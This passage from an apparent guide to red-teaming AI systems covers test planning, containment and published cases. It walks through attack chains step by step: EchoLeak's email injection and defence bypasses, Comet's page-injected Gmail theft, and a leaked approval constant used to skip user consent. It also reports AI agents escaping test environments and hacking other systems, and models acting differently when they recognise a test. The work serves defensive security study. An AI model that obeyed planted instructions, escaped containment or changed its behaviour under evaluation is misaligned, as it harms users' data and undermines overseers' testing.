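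The threat model also determines what the attacker knows. Dziemian and colleagues gave contestants more information than a stranger writing to an email assistant would have, but only one message in which to succeed, whereas the stranger could send follow-ups. Results also depend on the kind of product. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that when the model operated a screen, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

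Test results also depend on where the attacks come from. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. A team that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will probably overestimate the strong model's security.

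Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn against comparing applications by this rate alone. In their example, a banking chatbot needs to be tested with attacks about banking, or the score will be misleading. They also suggest averaging several runs, because a rate measured in one session may not recur in another. Two rates are comparable if the attacks, number of tries, permissions, defences and success rule are the same. A company can match these conditions much more easily for two versions of its own product than for two products from different makers.

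### When to stop

Testers should decide before they start how many times to try each scenario. They can base the number on what an attacker could do. If a stranger could send the email assistant 1,000 messages without anyone noticing, even an attack that works once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 failed tries in a row. Few teams have time to run that many by hand, but a program might manage it in a staging copy.

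A team that only wants to know whether an attack route exists can stop at the first success, but it shouldn't then report a success rate. A success on the third try might come from an attack that works a third of the time or from one that works once in fifty.

Some events should end a test immediately, such as a message that reaches a real customer, a change to live data, or a connection to an address that isn't on the map. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants everyone to agree beforehand on what to do after a fault or an urgent finding. If testers discover that any outsider can read the company's mail, they should tell the people responsible that day instead of saving it for the report.

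### Containing the test

In December 2026, Reuters reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers therefore need to map the test environment as well as the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

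The map should show every outside connection, including services that download software, and every stored credential an agent could find. Before the real test, the team can run a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address and see whether anything blocks it. Fake credentials are safer than real ones, and an alert on their use shows how far an agent has got. The attacker model needs the same restrictions as the target because it is instructed to break into systems.

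The email assistant can't be cut off completely, because its model runs on the supplier's servers. Testers can allow connections only to that model and send all outgoing mail to a dummy server that delivers nothing.

A model that recognises a test might behave differently, so a heavily artificial environment may affect the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites an automated review of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. The review concluded that in 43% of them the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a significant choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changes the model's behaviour or in which direction. A low measured attack rate could therefore understate the true rate, or it could be accurate. Testers can run the same attack once with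 obviously invented names and once with a realistic mailbox, and compare the results.

### What to record

Testers need to record enough for someone else to repeat the attack after the fix. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends saving everything an automated tool can log. For manual tests, it suggests taking screenshots of successful attacks and using a proxy, a program placed between the tester and the system that copies each input. The report should include the date, the preconditions, the attack route, why the team counted the result as a success, and whether the people running the system noticed the attack.

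For the email assistant, testers should keep the exact model version and settings, the system prompt, the passages the search retrieved, each tool call with its permissions, and the mail server's log, as well as the chat transcript. They should also record failed attempts, because developers can't tell how often an attack works from a report that lists three successes and leaves out 400 failures.

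Testers may not be able to reproduce a result even with a complete record of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks sometimes failed when repeated on the same model. Testers should repeat an important finding straight away, perhaps 20 times, and record how often the attack succeeds, because developers will need that rate later to judge the fix. An attack that worked only once may still be real, but it deserves a lower priority than one that works every time.

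After the tests, the team deletes its temporary accounts and asks staff to restore any filters or alerts they switched off. It also has to remove the documents and memories it planted, including any copies the system made. Otherwise, the system might give an employee the wrong telephone extension for the security desk months later.

### Tracing a finding to its component

Suppose that a planted email made the assistant send a stranger a confidential file. The model wrote the request, so developers may be inclined to blame the model. Testers can find out more by replaying the attack along the route on the map and changing one component at a time:

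| Change | What testers learn |
| --- | --- |
| Send the email through the real mail route again | Whether the filter failed or someone had switched it off for the test |
| Put the recorded email straight into the prompt | How often the model follows the instruction once it arrives |
| Repeat the request from an account that can't open the file | Whether the search component checks access rights |
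| Send the recorded model output to the mail tool | Whether the tool sends a file to a stranger without approval |

The theft of a file by email may involve several faults. If the mail tool sends anything the model requests, retraining the model will make the theft less frequent but still possible. Requiring approval in the tool would also stop attacks with different wording. It would not fix a search component that ignores access rights, so an employee without access to the file could still read its contents in a summary.

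The attack planners may not know why a component behaves as it does. The Japan AI Safety Institute has them confirm the preconditions with the developers and security staff, who later check the report for factual errors. A developer might point out that the test account had extra permissions, in which case the finding would reflect the test setup rather than the product. The managers responsible for the system write a separate final report on how the fault could harm the business.

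The same managers plan the fixes, and the institute suggests introducing them in stages. The company could switch off outgoing attachments that afternoon, add an approval step within the week, and redesign the search permissions over the next few months. Defences inside or around the model can't guarantee protection, so the institute recommends combining several of them.

### Testing the fix

After the fix, testers rerun the recorded attack. The number of failures they need to see depends on how often the attack succeeded before. If it succeeded half the time, five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time if the fix had done nothing. If it succeeded 6% of the time, they need about 50 failures in a row for similar confidence. Testing the repaired component on its own is quicker. If developers have added an approval step to the mail tool, testers can send the tool recorded requests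 and check that it holds every one.

Testers should do more than repeat the old attack, because a reworded email may get past a fix that blocks one phrase. They should also know what the fix does, try to get around it, and look for other routes on the map to the same action. If the assistant can no longer email a file to a stranger, it may still be able to put the file's contents in a calendar invitation.

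They also need to check that the product still does its job. An assistant that refuses to send any attachment would pass every security test, and employees would probably go back to forwarding files themselves.

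## Documented cases, from map to vulnerability

Red teams that publish their findings usually describe the attack and the fix but not how they mapped the system. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) is an exception, describing how the security company mapped an AI browser before attacking it. Readers have to reconstruct much of the map from the attack for Microsoft's exercises and for EchoLeak, a flaw that outsiders found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Working backward like this makes the route to a vulnerability look more obvious than it was to the testers.

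### An old video library

Microsoft's red team tested a product that uses generative AI to process videos that users upload. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team scanned the services behind the product and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free library for reading and converting video.

That library opened files from strangers and could make connections inside the company's network. A map recording those two facts would have been enough to suspect server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to machines the attacker can't reach directly.

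The testers made a malicious playlist file. Playlists of this type are short text files that list where the pieces of a video are stored, and software that opens one fetches each piece. The testers uploaded the file and checked the application's responses for details of internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the flaw could have let an attacker reach those resources and gain privileges. They don't say how far the testers got.

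The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage from undiscovered ones. A retest should therefore cover both the old file and the library's connections.

The AI model played no part in this attack or in another case that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, in which researchers used token lengths to reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. On a map of the system, the second vulnerability is in the data flow between the application and the user, and only a more secure way of sending the data could fix it.

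### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history, and only people inside the organisation can use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal that material by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click anything, because the theft happened when they later asked Copilot a question and its search fetched the email.

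Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack in enough detail to reconstruct the trust boundaries it crossed:

1. A stranger's email enters the company's mail system.
2. The search puts part of the email into the prompt, next to the company's own documents.
3. The model's answer goes to the employee's browser. It contains an image whose address includes company data.
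4. The browser requests the image from a Microsoft service.
5. That service fetches the attacker's address, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

This route has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, outside text and a way to send data out. When Aim published the flaw, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A tester with this map would therefore have had good reason to suspect a leak. It was much less obvious that the attack would succeed, because Microsoft had several defences along the route.

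| Defence | What it did | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection classifier | Screened text before it reached the model | The researchers worded the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Removed outside links and images from answers | It didn't recognise a less common way of writing them |
| Browser policy | Loaded images only from approved sites | One approved Microsoft service would fetch any address it received |
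| Source references | Told the employee which documents Copilot had used | The email told its reader not to mention it, and the model complied |

Four defences would rarely all fail by chance, but the researchers could work on them one at a time. Their first complete attack required the employee to click a link. The next required the employee to accept an invitation to a website, and the last required neither.

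Ravia places the central fault at the second boundary and calls it an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company made the model use internal data without the employee's consent. The classifier was the main protection there, and once the email had passed it, nothing reliably stopped the email's text from making the model use company documents.

Copilot's search was another obstacle because Aim didn't know how it selected documents. The researchers sent one long email with sections on common subjects such as staff onboarding and leave, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it when a user asked an ordinary question.

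Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

Less is public about the fix than about the attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, and that Copilot now strips the less common links and images from incoming content. They also rate eight possible defences against each step of the attack, but they ran no experiments, so the ratings are theoretical.

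A year later, another security company found a similar way to get data out of the same product. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the attacker puts instructions in a link to Microsoft's website, and the victim has to click it once. Copilot's answer again contains an image, which the browser requests before the software finishes making the answer safe. The request goes to Bing, an approved site, and Bing fetches the attacker's address.

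Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Anyone who had checked which of those sites would fetch an outside address could well have found this data leak a year earlier. Microsoft has patched SearchLeak too, and Varonis recommends that companies check their lists for other sites that fetch outside addresses.

### A chatbot user in distress

Microsoft's red team has also tested how a chatbot responds to people in distress, a scenario with no attacker. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers posed as users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. The researchers name poor safety training as the weakness and damage to the user's wellbeing as the possible harm. They report no failure rate or fix, so the case illustrates test design but gives little evidence of how safe the chatbot was.

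Here the most important part of the map is the list of users. Microsoft (2025) says business users and consumers face different risks and require different red teaming. For example, a chatbot that checks invoices will probably have few grieving users, while one that people talk to when they are lonely could have many.

A map of the second chatbot might also record how long conversations last, whether the system remembers earlier ones, and whether it can transfer a user to a person. These entries are a reconstruction, but they point to specific possible vulnerabilities. A chatbot that agrees with users about everything else may also agree when a user says their situation is hopeless. If it doesn't remember earlier conversations, it may also overlook what the user said the day before.

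The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it, so a tester can't judge it by reading the answer alone. "Take a few days away from everyone" is reasonable advice for someone tired of a busy office, but not for someone who has just said they don't want to live.

This also makes the results hard to score, and Bullwinkel and colleagues find model judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Microsoft was therefore writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and possible harms grouped by severity.

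Testers also need to repeat the conversations. To test an image generator for gender stereotypes, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. If testers repeated a distressed conversation 50 times, someone would have to read every version, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers who see disturbing material need to be able to stop and get support.

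Developers could retrain the model or change the product around it, for example by adding a reliable way to connect the user to a helpline. The retest should include ordinary conversations about sadness, to check that they don't all end with a helpline number.

### From an error message to stolen data

Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe an operation in which the testers had to map part of the system themselves. The testers first identified the system's internal functions by prompting it in a language that is rare in training data. They then planted content that made the model write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data.

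Bryan (2024), in *AIRT Wrapped*, a set of slides by a leader of Microsoft's AI red team, shows a very similar attack in more detail. It may be the same operation, although the slides don't say so:

1. The attacker sent deliberately incorrect queries in languages that are rare in training data, and debugging information in the responses revealed internal functions.
2. The attacker called those functions in various ways. A faulty call leaked a constant, apparently a fixed value that the software used to confirm a person's approval.
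3. The system was supposed to ask the user before it sent a text message. The attacker injected a function call that included the constant, which bypassed the question.
4. The model read data on the device and sent it to the attacker.

No single entry on a map of this system would look very alarming. Users see error messages, functions read data from the device, and an approval step protects outgoing messages. Testers would become suspicious if they asked where the software records the approval. If the model can supply that record, an attacker who controls the model's output can supply it too.

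Bryan's slides don't give the fix. A sensible one would store the approval where the model can't write to it and tie it to a specific message. Removing debugging details from error messages would also help, but mainly by slowing attackers, who might learn about the functions some other way.

A team that gets a list of functions from the developers can skip the first step of this attack, but it should still check whether an outsider could obtain the list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that many of its red team's highest-impact attacks over the previous year depended on such details, which testers could often get just by asking the system. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes how Copilot Personal revealed its own weaknesses to researchers in a similar way.

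The weakness that Microsoft exploited most consistently in those tests was that human approval could be bypassed. Testers sometimes wore people down with repeated requests or split a dangerous action into steps that each looked too minor to review. A map that only notes "user approves" would hide both problems, so it should also record what the user sees and how often the system requests approval.

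### Comet, a browser with an assistant

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read pages, search the user's browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test it before launch. The audit took place in April 2025, and the account of it appeared in February 2026.

Trail of Bits divided the system into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The computer held browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that can keep someone logged in to a website). The servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history carried data between the zones. Based on these routes, the testers suspected that a web page could make the assistant take private data from a site where the user was logged in, or act in the user's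 name.

For the test, Trail of Bits assumed that a user would ask for a summary of a page an attacker controlled. It built five exploits from four techniques: false instructions for making the summary, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. Every exploit sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often each one worked.

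In several exploits, the page told the assistant to open an address that looked like part of the same website but redirected to Gmail. Testers who recorded only the addresses the assistant requested would have missed the redirect, so the map should show where each request ends up.

One exploit depended on three words that the testers had accidentally misspelled in a fake warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fake and ignored it. If they had spelled the words correctly the first time, they might have abandoned the approach without learning that it could work.

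Trail of Bits recommended that developers assign separate levels of trust to system instructions, user requests and outside content, and give agents only the permissions they need. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work helped the company close the gaps before launch. The company may have fixed the five exploits, but the underlying fault remained. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes an August 2025 finding by the makers of Brave, a rival browser, that Comet still passed page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

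Perplexity has since worked on detecting injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Three models classified the pages, and 58,036 received at least four of six votes for containing an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The researchers then trained detectors partly on these real injections. Their text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format.

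Chen and colleagues also built a program that revises an injection after seeing how an agent responds. The revised attacks succeeded 78.79% of the time on average, while the originals had worked on only a few percent of tasks. Blocking access to logged-in accounts while the assistant summarises a page would protect the user's mailbox more reliably than a detector, but would be somewhat less convenient.

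### A tool offered by mistake

In May 2026, Microsoft described a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. The first had let researchers launch a calculator. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in the cloud. Helper functions on the host computer, where the agent itself runs, move files in and out of the sandbox.

In one version of the toolkit, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file. Injected instructions could make an agent write a program in the sandbox and save it to a host folder where Windows would run it the next time someone signed in. The upload function accepted any file path on the host, so it could copy stored credentials into the sandbox.

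Microsoft doesn't explain how its researchers noticed the function. A diagram based on the intended design could have hidden the fault, because it would have shown the sandbox as a closed boundary. Testers could find the fault by listing the tools the running agent offers its model and comparing them with those the developers meant to offer. Microsoft removed the mark, so the model can no longer call the download function, and added a check on where developers' own code may save files.

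### Where each fault appeared on the map

The third column of this table is partly a judgement, since nobody ran a separate model-only test in these cases for comparison.

| Case | Part of the map that exposes the fault | Would a test of the model alone have found it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video application | Library version and network access | No, because the model had no part in it |
| EchoLeak | Route from the mailbox to the prompt, and approved image sites | Only that the model follows planted instructions |
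| User in distress | Users and setting | Probably, with the right conversations |
| Microsoft's chained attack | Error messages, internal functions and approval step | At most, a weakness in less common languages |
| Comet | Tools that connect web pages with logged-in accounts | Only that the model follows planted instructions |
| Semantic Kernel | Tools offered to the model | No, because the toolkit offered the wrong tool |

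For EchoLeak and Comet, testing the model alone could have revealed part of the fault, but it wouldn't have shown that email would leave the company or the user's account. Even the part that such a test could reveal is hard to find without a realistic task. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but follow the same injection while doing a job for a user.

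Microsoft's red team likewise concludes from a year of tests that "model-level evaluation alone" won't reveal attacks that bypass human approval without a click, or agents that gain privileges from one another. The team gives no counts, but both faults depend on software that a model alone doesn't have.

The test with distressed users requires much less of the product. A team could run it on the model alone, if someone had first recorded that grieving or suicidal people might use the chatbot.

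## Whether mapping first finds more, and what it misses

Someone planning a red team needs to know whether, for the same effort, mapping a system's purpose, components and data first finds more of the vulnerabilities that matter than starting with generic attacks. Published cases can't show how often mapping is worth the time, because companies have little reason to write up an exercise in which it led to no findings.

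Mapping takes time that testers could otherwise spend looking for flaws. If two teams have 100 hours each and one spends 30 of them on a map, that team has to find important flaws about 1.4 times as fast in the remaining 70 hours to find as many as the other team. A fair trial would randomly assign testers of similar skill to the two approaches, count the mapping hours, and have judges rate the flaws without knowing which team found them. The closest studies don't meet this standard. They mostly compare programs instead of teams of people, and they rarely hold effort constant.

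### Programs that follow data between tools

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, come closest to a direct comparison. They built a fuzzer, a program that tests software by sending it many varied inputs, and used it on 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them. It works in three steps:

1. The fuzzer reads the tools' code to find those that can do something dangerous with their input, such as run it as a command. It then works backwards to find which other tools could supply that input.
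2. It writes a request that should make the agent use those tools in that order. If the agent does something else, the fuzzer revises the request and tries again.
3. It sends attacks along the route, rewords any that the model refuses, and checks whether the dangerous action really happened.

The fuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of those vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. For example, an agent might search for a software fix, download it, save it and run it. Each step suits the task, but together they let a stranger's file run on the computer.

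The researchers then removed one part of the fuzzer at a time:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Types found, out of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 365 | 5 |
| Without the map of tool sequences | 63 | 3 |
| Without revision of requests | 96 | 4 |
| Without rewording of attacks | 132 | 5 |

Removing the map reduced performance the most. Without it, the program found 63 flaws, exactly the number that needed only one tool. This makes the comparison less decisive than it looks, because it mostly confirms that a program that can't follow sequences misses the flaws that depend on them. A person using generic attacks might find some of those flaws.

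The versions may also have used very different numbers of tokens. The complete fuzzer used 120.8 million, or about a million for every three flaws it found. The version without the map would have matched that rate if it used about 21 million, which is possible because it had far fewer routes to try. Wu and colleagues don't report how many tokens it used.

A map is also of little use without good attacks. The fuzzer found only about a quarter of the flaws when it had the traced routes but did not revise its requests.

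The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws matter. The agents had 199 tools that could do something dangerous, so some of the 365 flaws must share a tool, and one repair might remove several. In 225 cases the attacker was the agent's own user. That is serious when a company runs the agent for many customers, but much less so when people run it on their own computers, where they could type the same command themselves. A team would need to know the system's purpose to tell which situation applies.

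Other researchers have found serious flaws by analysing agents' code before attacking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found 34 high-risk flaws in 20 widely used agents and had received 23 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They report 33 times the precision of an earlier approach, which means fewer false alarms but doesn't show that the method finds more flaws per hour. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a program that traces how an agent takes up and releases computing resources. In 16 of 20 agents, the program found a total of 36 previously unknown flaws that attackers could use to exhaust those resources.

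The 238 projects that AgentFlow flagged contained 4,357 suspected routes from a prompt to a powerful tool. In 129 of the projects, the tool could send something outside. Wang and colleagues checked a sample by reading the code and did not attack the agents, so their count is weaker evidence of exploitable flaws than Wu and colleagues' count.

### Attacks fitted to the target

In the agent-hijacking tests, new attacks fitted to one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The attacks also worked in systems that the red teamers hadn't used to develop them, so the tests support fitting attacks to a model more than they support system-specific testing, for which they are often the first evidence cited. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed "even without detailed information about the specific environment". It also describes "universal" attacks from the later public competition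 that often carried over to other models and scenarios, which is further evidence against the idea that an attacker needs a detailed map.

However, a success rate covers only the harmful tasks someone thought to include. Before its tests, CAISI added several that the standard set lacked. In these, the attacker tried to make the agent download and run a program, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or write a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied. A tester has to know that the agent can read a calendar and send email to think of the phishing task. Generic wording may be enough to take over the agent, but testers can use the map to work out what an attacker could then do with it.

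A black-box method can also adapt to its target. *AgentVigil* (2025) describes a fuzzer that needs no inside knowledge of the agent, so it suits commercial products whose code testers can't get. The fuzzer picks an attack from a collection, alters it, tries it on the agent, scores the result and adds promising versions to the collection. But its only feedback is whether each attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues' program can read the agent's code, so it can also measure how close a failed attempt came to a dangerous function. That information could save a lot of time when almost every attempt fails.

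### What inside access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of inside knowledge that debates about access often mix up. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access is much closer to a system map, since it covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details and earlier test results.

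The technical evidence is better for white-box access. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's internal values, then tried them on the closed models. This is a good argument for studying weights, but a diagram of a system such as an email assistant doesn't give testers access to them.

The case for outside-the-box access rests more on reasoning. If testers learn that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, they can look for biases that group might have introduced. If they know what the developer has already tested, they can test something else. They can also test a filter separately from the model behind it, which the contestants at DEF CON could not do. These points are sensible, but Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not measure how many more flaws a team finds with this access.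 They also acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand produce some of the best attacks on language models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is an important advantage over documents. A developer's diagram may include an approval step, but testers have to ask the system to send an email to find out whether the step works. The results cover only the inputs they try and the version they test. Black-box evidence is therefore a reason to test whatever the map contains, but it doesn't settle whether to draw the map first.

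### Two critiques from 2025

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams have neglected the preparation that cybersecurity teams treat as standard. It compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning with the client, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. The comparison also found no cyber paper that described an attack on an AI component.

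Sinha and colleagues also criticise weak threat models. Some studies report as a success getting a model to produce text that anyone could find with a web search, or slightly raising an attack's success rate, without examining what harm would follow. Real attackers use the weakest part of a system, which may be ordinary software. The researchers therefore want red teams to state who the attacker is, base that on evidence about real attackers, and agree on rules with the client before they start.

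Their count of papers shows what researchers publish, which may differ from what company teams do. Researchers who publish a new jailbreak have little reason to include a network diagram. Still, the count suggests that a newcomer who learned from the research literature could easily think red teaming begins with prompts.

One example favours generic attacks. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Testing those models with a stored copy of the attack might have revealed the problem without anyone mapping the systems first.

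Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that cybersecurity rules could impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. They reply that attackers don't distinguish between an AI problem and a software problem. That reply fits a stolen mailbox better than harm to a grieving user, which involves no attacker. For such harms, they recommend consulting psychologists and other specialists, which goes well beyond the usual cybersecurity exercise.

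Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that most teams arrive too late. By the time a product exists, nobody is likely to ask whether it should. They want red teams to challenge decisions at seven stages of a system's life:

| Stage | A question for the red team |
| --- | --- |
| Inception | Does this problem need AI at all? |
| Design | Could the components interact in ways nobody expects? |
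| Data | Whom does the data leave out, and who could poison it? |
| Development | Could an outside library compromise the product? |
| Deployment | What happens if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a gradual change in behaviour? |
| Retirement | What remains in the backups, and what still depends on the system? |

Macro-level red teaming covers a system's whole life cycle, while micro-level red teaming tests the model itself. Each should inform the other. For instance, if testers learn that a model follows instructions in emails, the company may want to reconsider connecting it to a mailbox.

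The Japanese and OWASP sequences have no step for the retirement stage. This omission matters because a company could switch off its email assistant but leave behind a searchable copy of everyone's mail and a service account that can still send messages.

Majumdar and colleagues do not test whether their framework finds more flaws. They admit that it requires organisational changes and tools that developers haven't built yet, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. The framework is also very broad. A team with two weeks before a launch can't examine every decision made since the product began, so it would still have to choose where to look.

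### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its review of six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises differed in their goals, testers, access and time, and followed no common reporting standard. Only half published specific examples of harmful output, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

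The researchers also found that 69 of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while just 19 dealt only with harms that nobody wants in any setting, such as leaks of private information. This imbalance is a problem for judging red teaming by whether it finds the vulnerabilities that matter.

Feffer and colleagues think red teaming comes close to security theater when companies or regulators treat it as the answer to every risk. But they report that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Releasing a model after a red team finds faults isn't necessarily theater either, since the developer may have fixed them. However, outsiders often couldn't tell, because developers published few details about the fixes.

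Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works, and respond with their experience at Microsoft. The example of the outdated video library is a good answer to the strongest accusation, because the team found a real flaw and the developers changed the product. But a company's account of its own successes can't show how many flaws its team missed.

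Published procedures have improved since Feffer and colleagues wrote in January 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute and OWASP now describe what a team should do at each step. A company can still follow a procedure for show, by drawing every diagram and then running only two weak tests. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including why the team chose one vulnerability over others, what would count as success and who must fix the faults. A company that publishes its answers before testing would find it harder to redefine success afterwards.

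### Maps that go out of date

A map can be correct on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. The usual remedy is to remap when something changes. Srivastava and colleagues likewise want red teaming to be cyclical, especially after a change to an application's structure. Starting again from nothing every time would be wasteful, so a team can match the work to the change:

| Change | What to check on the map | What to test again |
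| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Abilities and use of tools | Attacks that failed because the old model couldn't follow them |
| Edited system prompt | Stated purpose and prohibitions | Prompt injections and ordinary tasks |
| New or updated tool | Data flows and permissions | Every route from outside text to that tool |
| New data source | Who can write to it and read it | Poisoning and access rights |
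| New group of users | Purpose and possible harms | Ordinary use by people in that group |

Software makes frequent remapping much more practical. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per project, so developers could run it whenever they change the code. However, it recognises 143 kinds of statement from five agent frameworks, and someone has to update that list as the frameworks change.

Remapping when a system changes also depends on somebody noticing the change. The supplier of a rented model or a remote tool may alter it without telling anyone. A small set of nightly tests could reveal a large difference in behaviour but would probably miss a slight one. Some changes don't involve any component. If employees gradually stop reading the assistant's replies before approving them, the approval step protects the company less but looks the same on the map.

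Maps may also be incomplete from the start. AgentFlow missed nine risks in 100 agents, which Wang and colleagues traced mainly to custom code around commands and tools, and to tools that the program attached only while it was running. A person who relied on the framework's documentation could miss the same things. Watching the running system can fill some of these gaps, but a week of observation won't reveal an export that runs once a year.

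### What a shared map can hide

A detailed map may lead testers to all look in the same places. If the mail tool is circled in red, they will probably spend their time there and may never look at the calendar. Feffer and colleagues describe a trade-off between specific instructions, which can bias testers towards problems that planners already expect, and vague ones, which can produce findings that have little to do with real use.

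Adding open-ended testing to the planned scenarios partly addresses what mapping misses, but testers can still fall back on habit. In one of the six exercises, testers with limited time and broad instructions kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdworkers in such exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Giving open-ended testers more time, and less reward for repeating a known failure, might help as much as having them work without the map.

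A company can also hire a separate team that receives no map. This might help, since outsiders found EchoLeak after Microsoft had built several defences against that kind of attack. Outsiders may also be more willing to recommend delaying a product, although Feffer and colleagues point out that outsiders often lack the power to delay it.

The overlap between two teams gives a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose that the team with the map finds 20 flaws, the team without it finds 15, and 10 are the same. Together they have found 25 different flaws. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common:

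20 × 15 / 10 = 30

By this estimate, about five flaws remain. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Testers who learned from the same catalogues will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the true number is probably higher.

The second team is expensive, and may spend days discovering what it could have read in one document. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the map for the first half of the exercise and provide it for the second half. The company gets some independent findings, and the outsiders can still test routes they couldn't see without the map. This arrangement won't reveal a blind spot that both teams share, such as a language that nobody on either team speaks.

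### Abilities that nobody drew

Some failures come from abilities that a system diagram doesn't show. Suppose a company gives its assistant a tool for running short programs so that it can add up columns in a spreadsheet. The original model uses the tool only for that. A more capable replacement might also use it to search the company's network, even though the tool and its connections haven't changed.

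Majumdar and colleagues expect more of these surprises from agents that work with people, tools and other agents, and they recommend threat models that include these interactions. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI itself could be the adversary, like an employee who turns against a company. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk. That judgement looks out of date after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

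Testers can map what each component is permitted to do and assume that a model may eventually try all of it. If the spreadsheet tool has no network connection, a more capable model can't use it to search the network without finding a flaw in the isolation. The team can also run open-ended tests on each new model to learn what it attempts.

Permissions are much less useful against harm done with words. An assistant that is only allowed to write summaries can still mislead their readers, and a more persuasive model might do so more effectively. Open-ended tests are also limited, because testers may not recognise an ability they have never seen, or may not give the model a task that reveals it.

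### Why an empty result does not show safety

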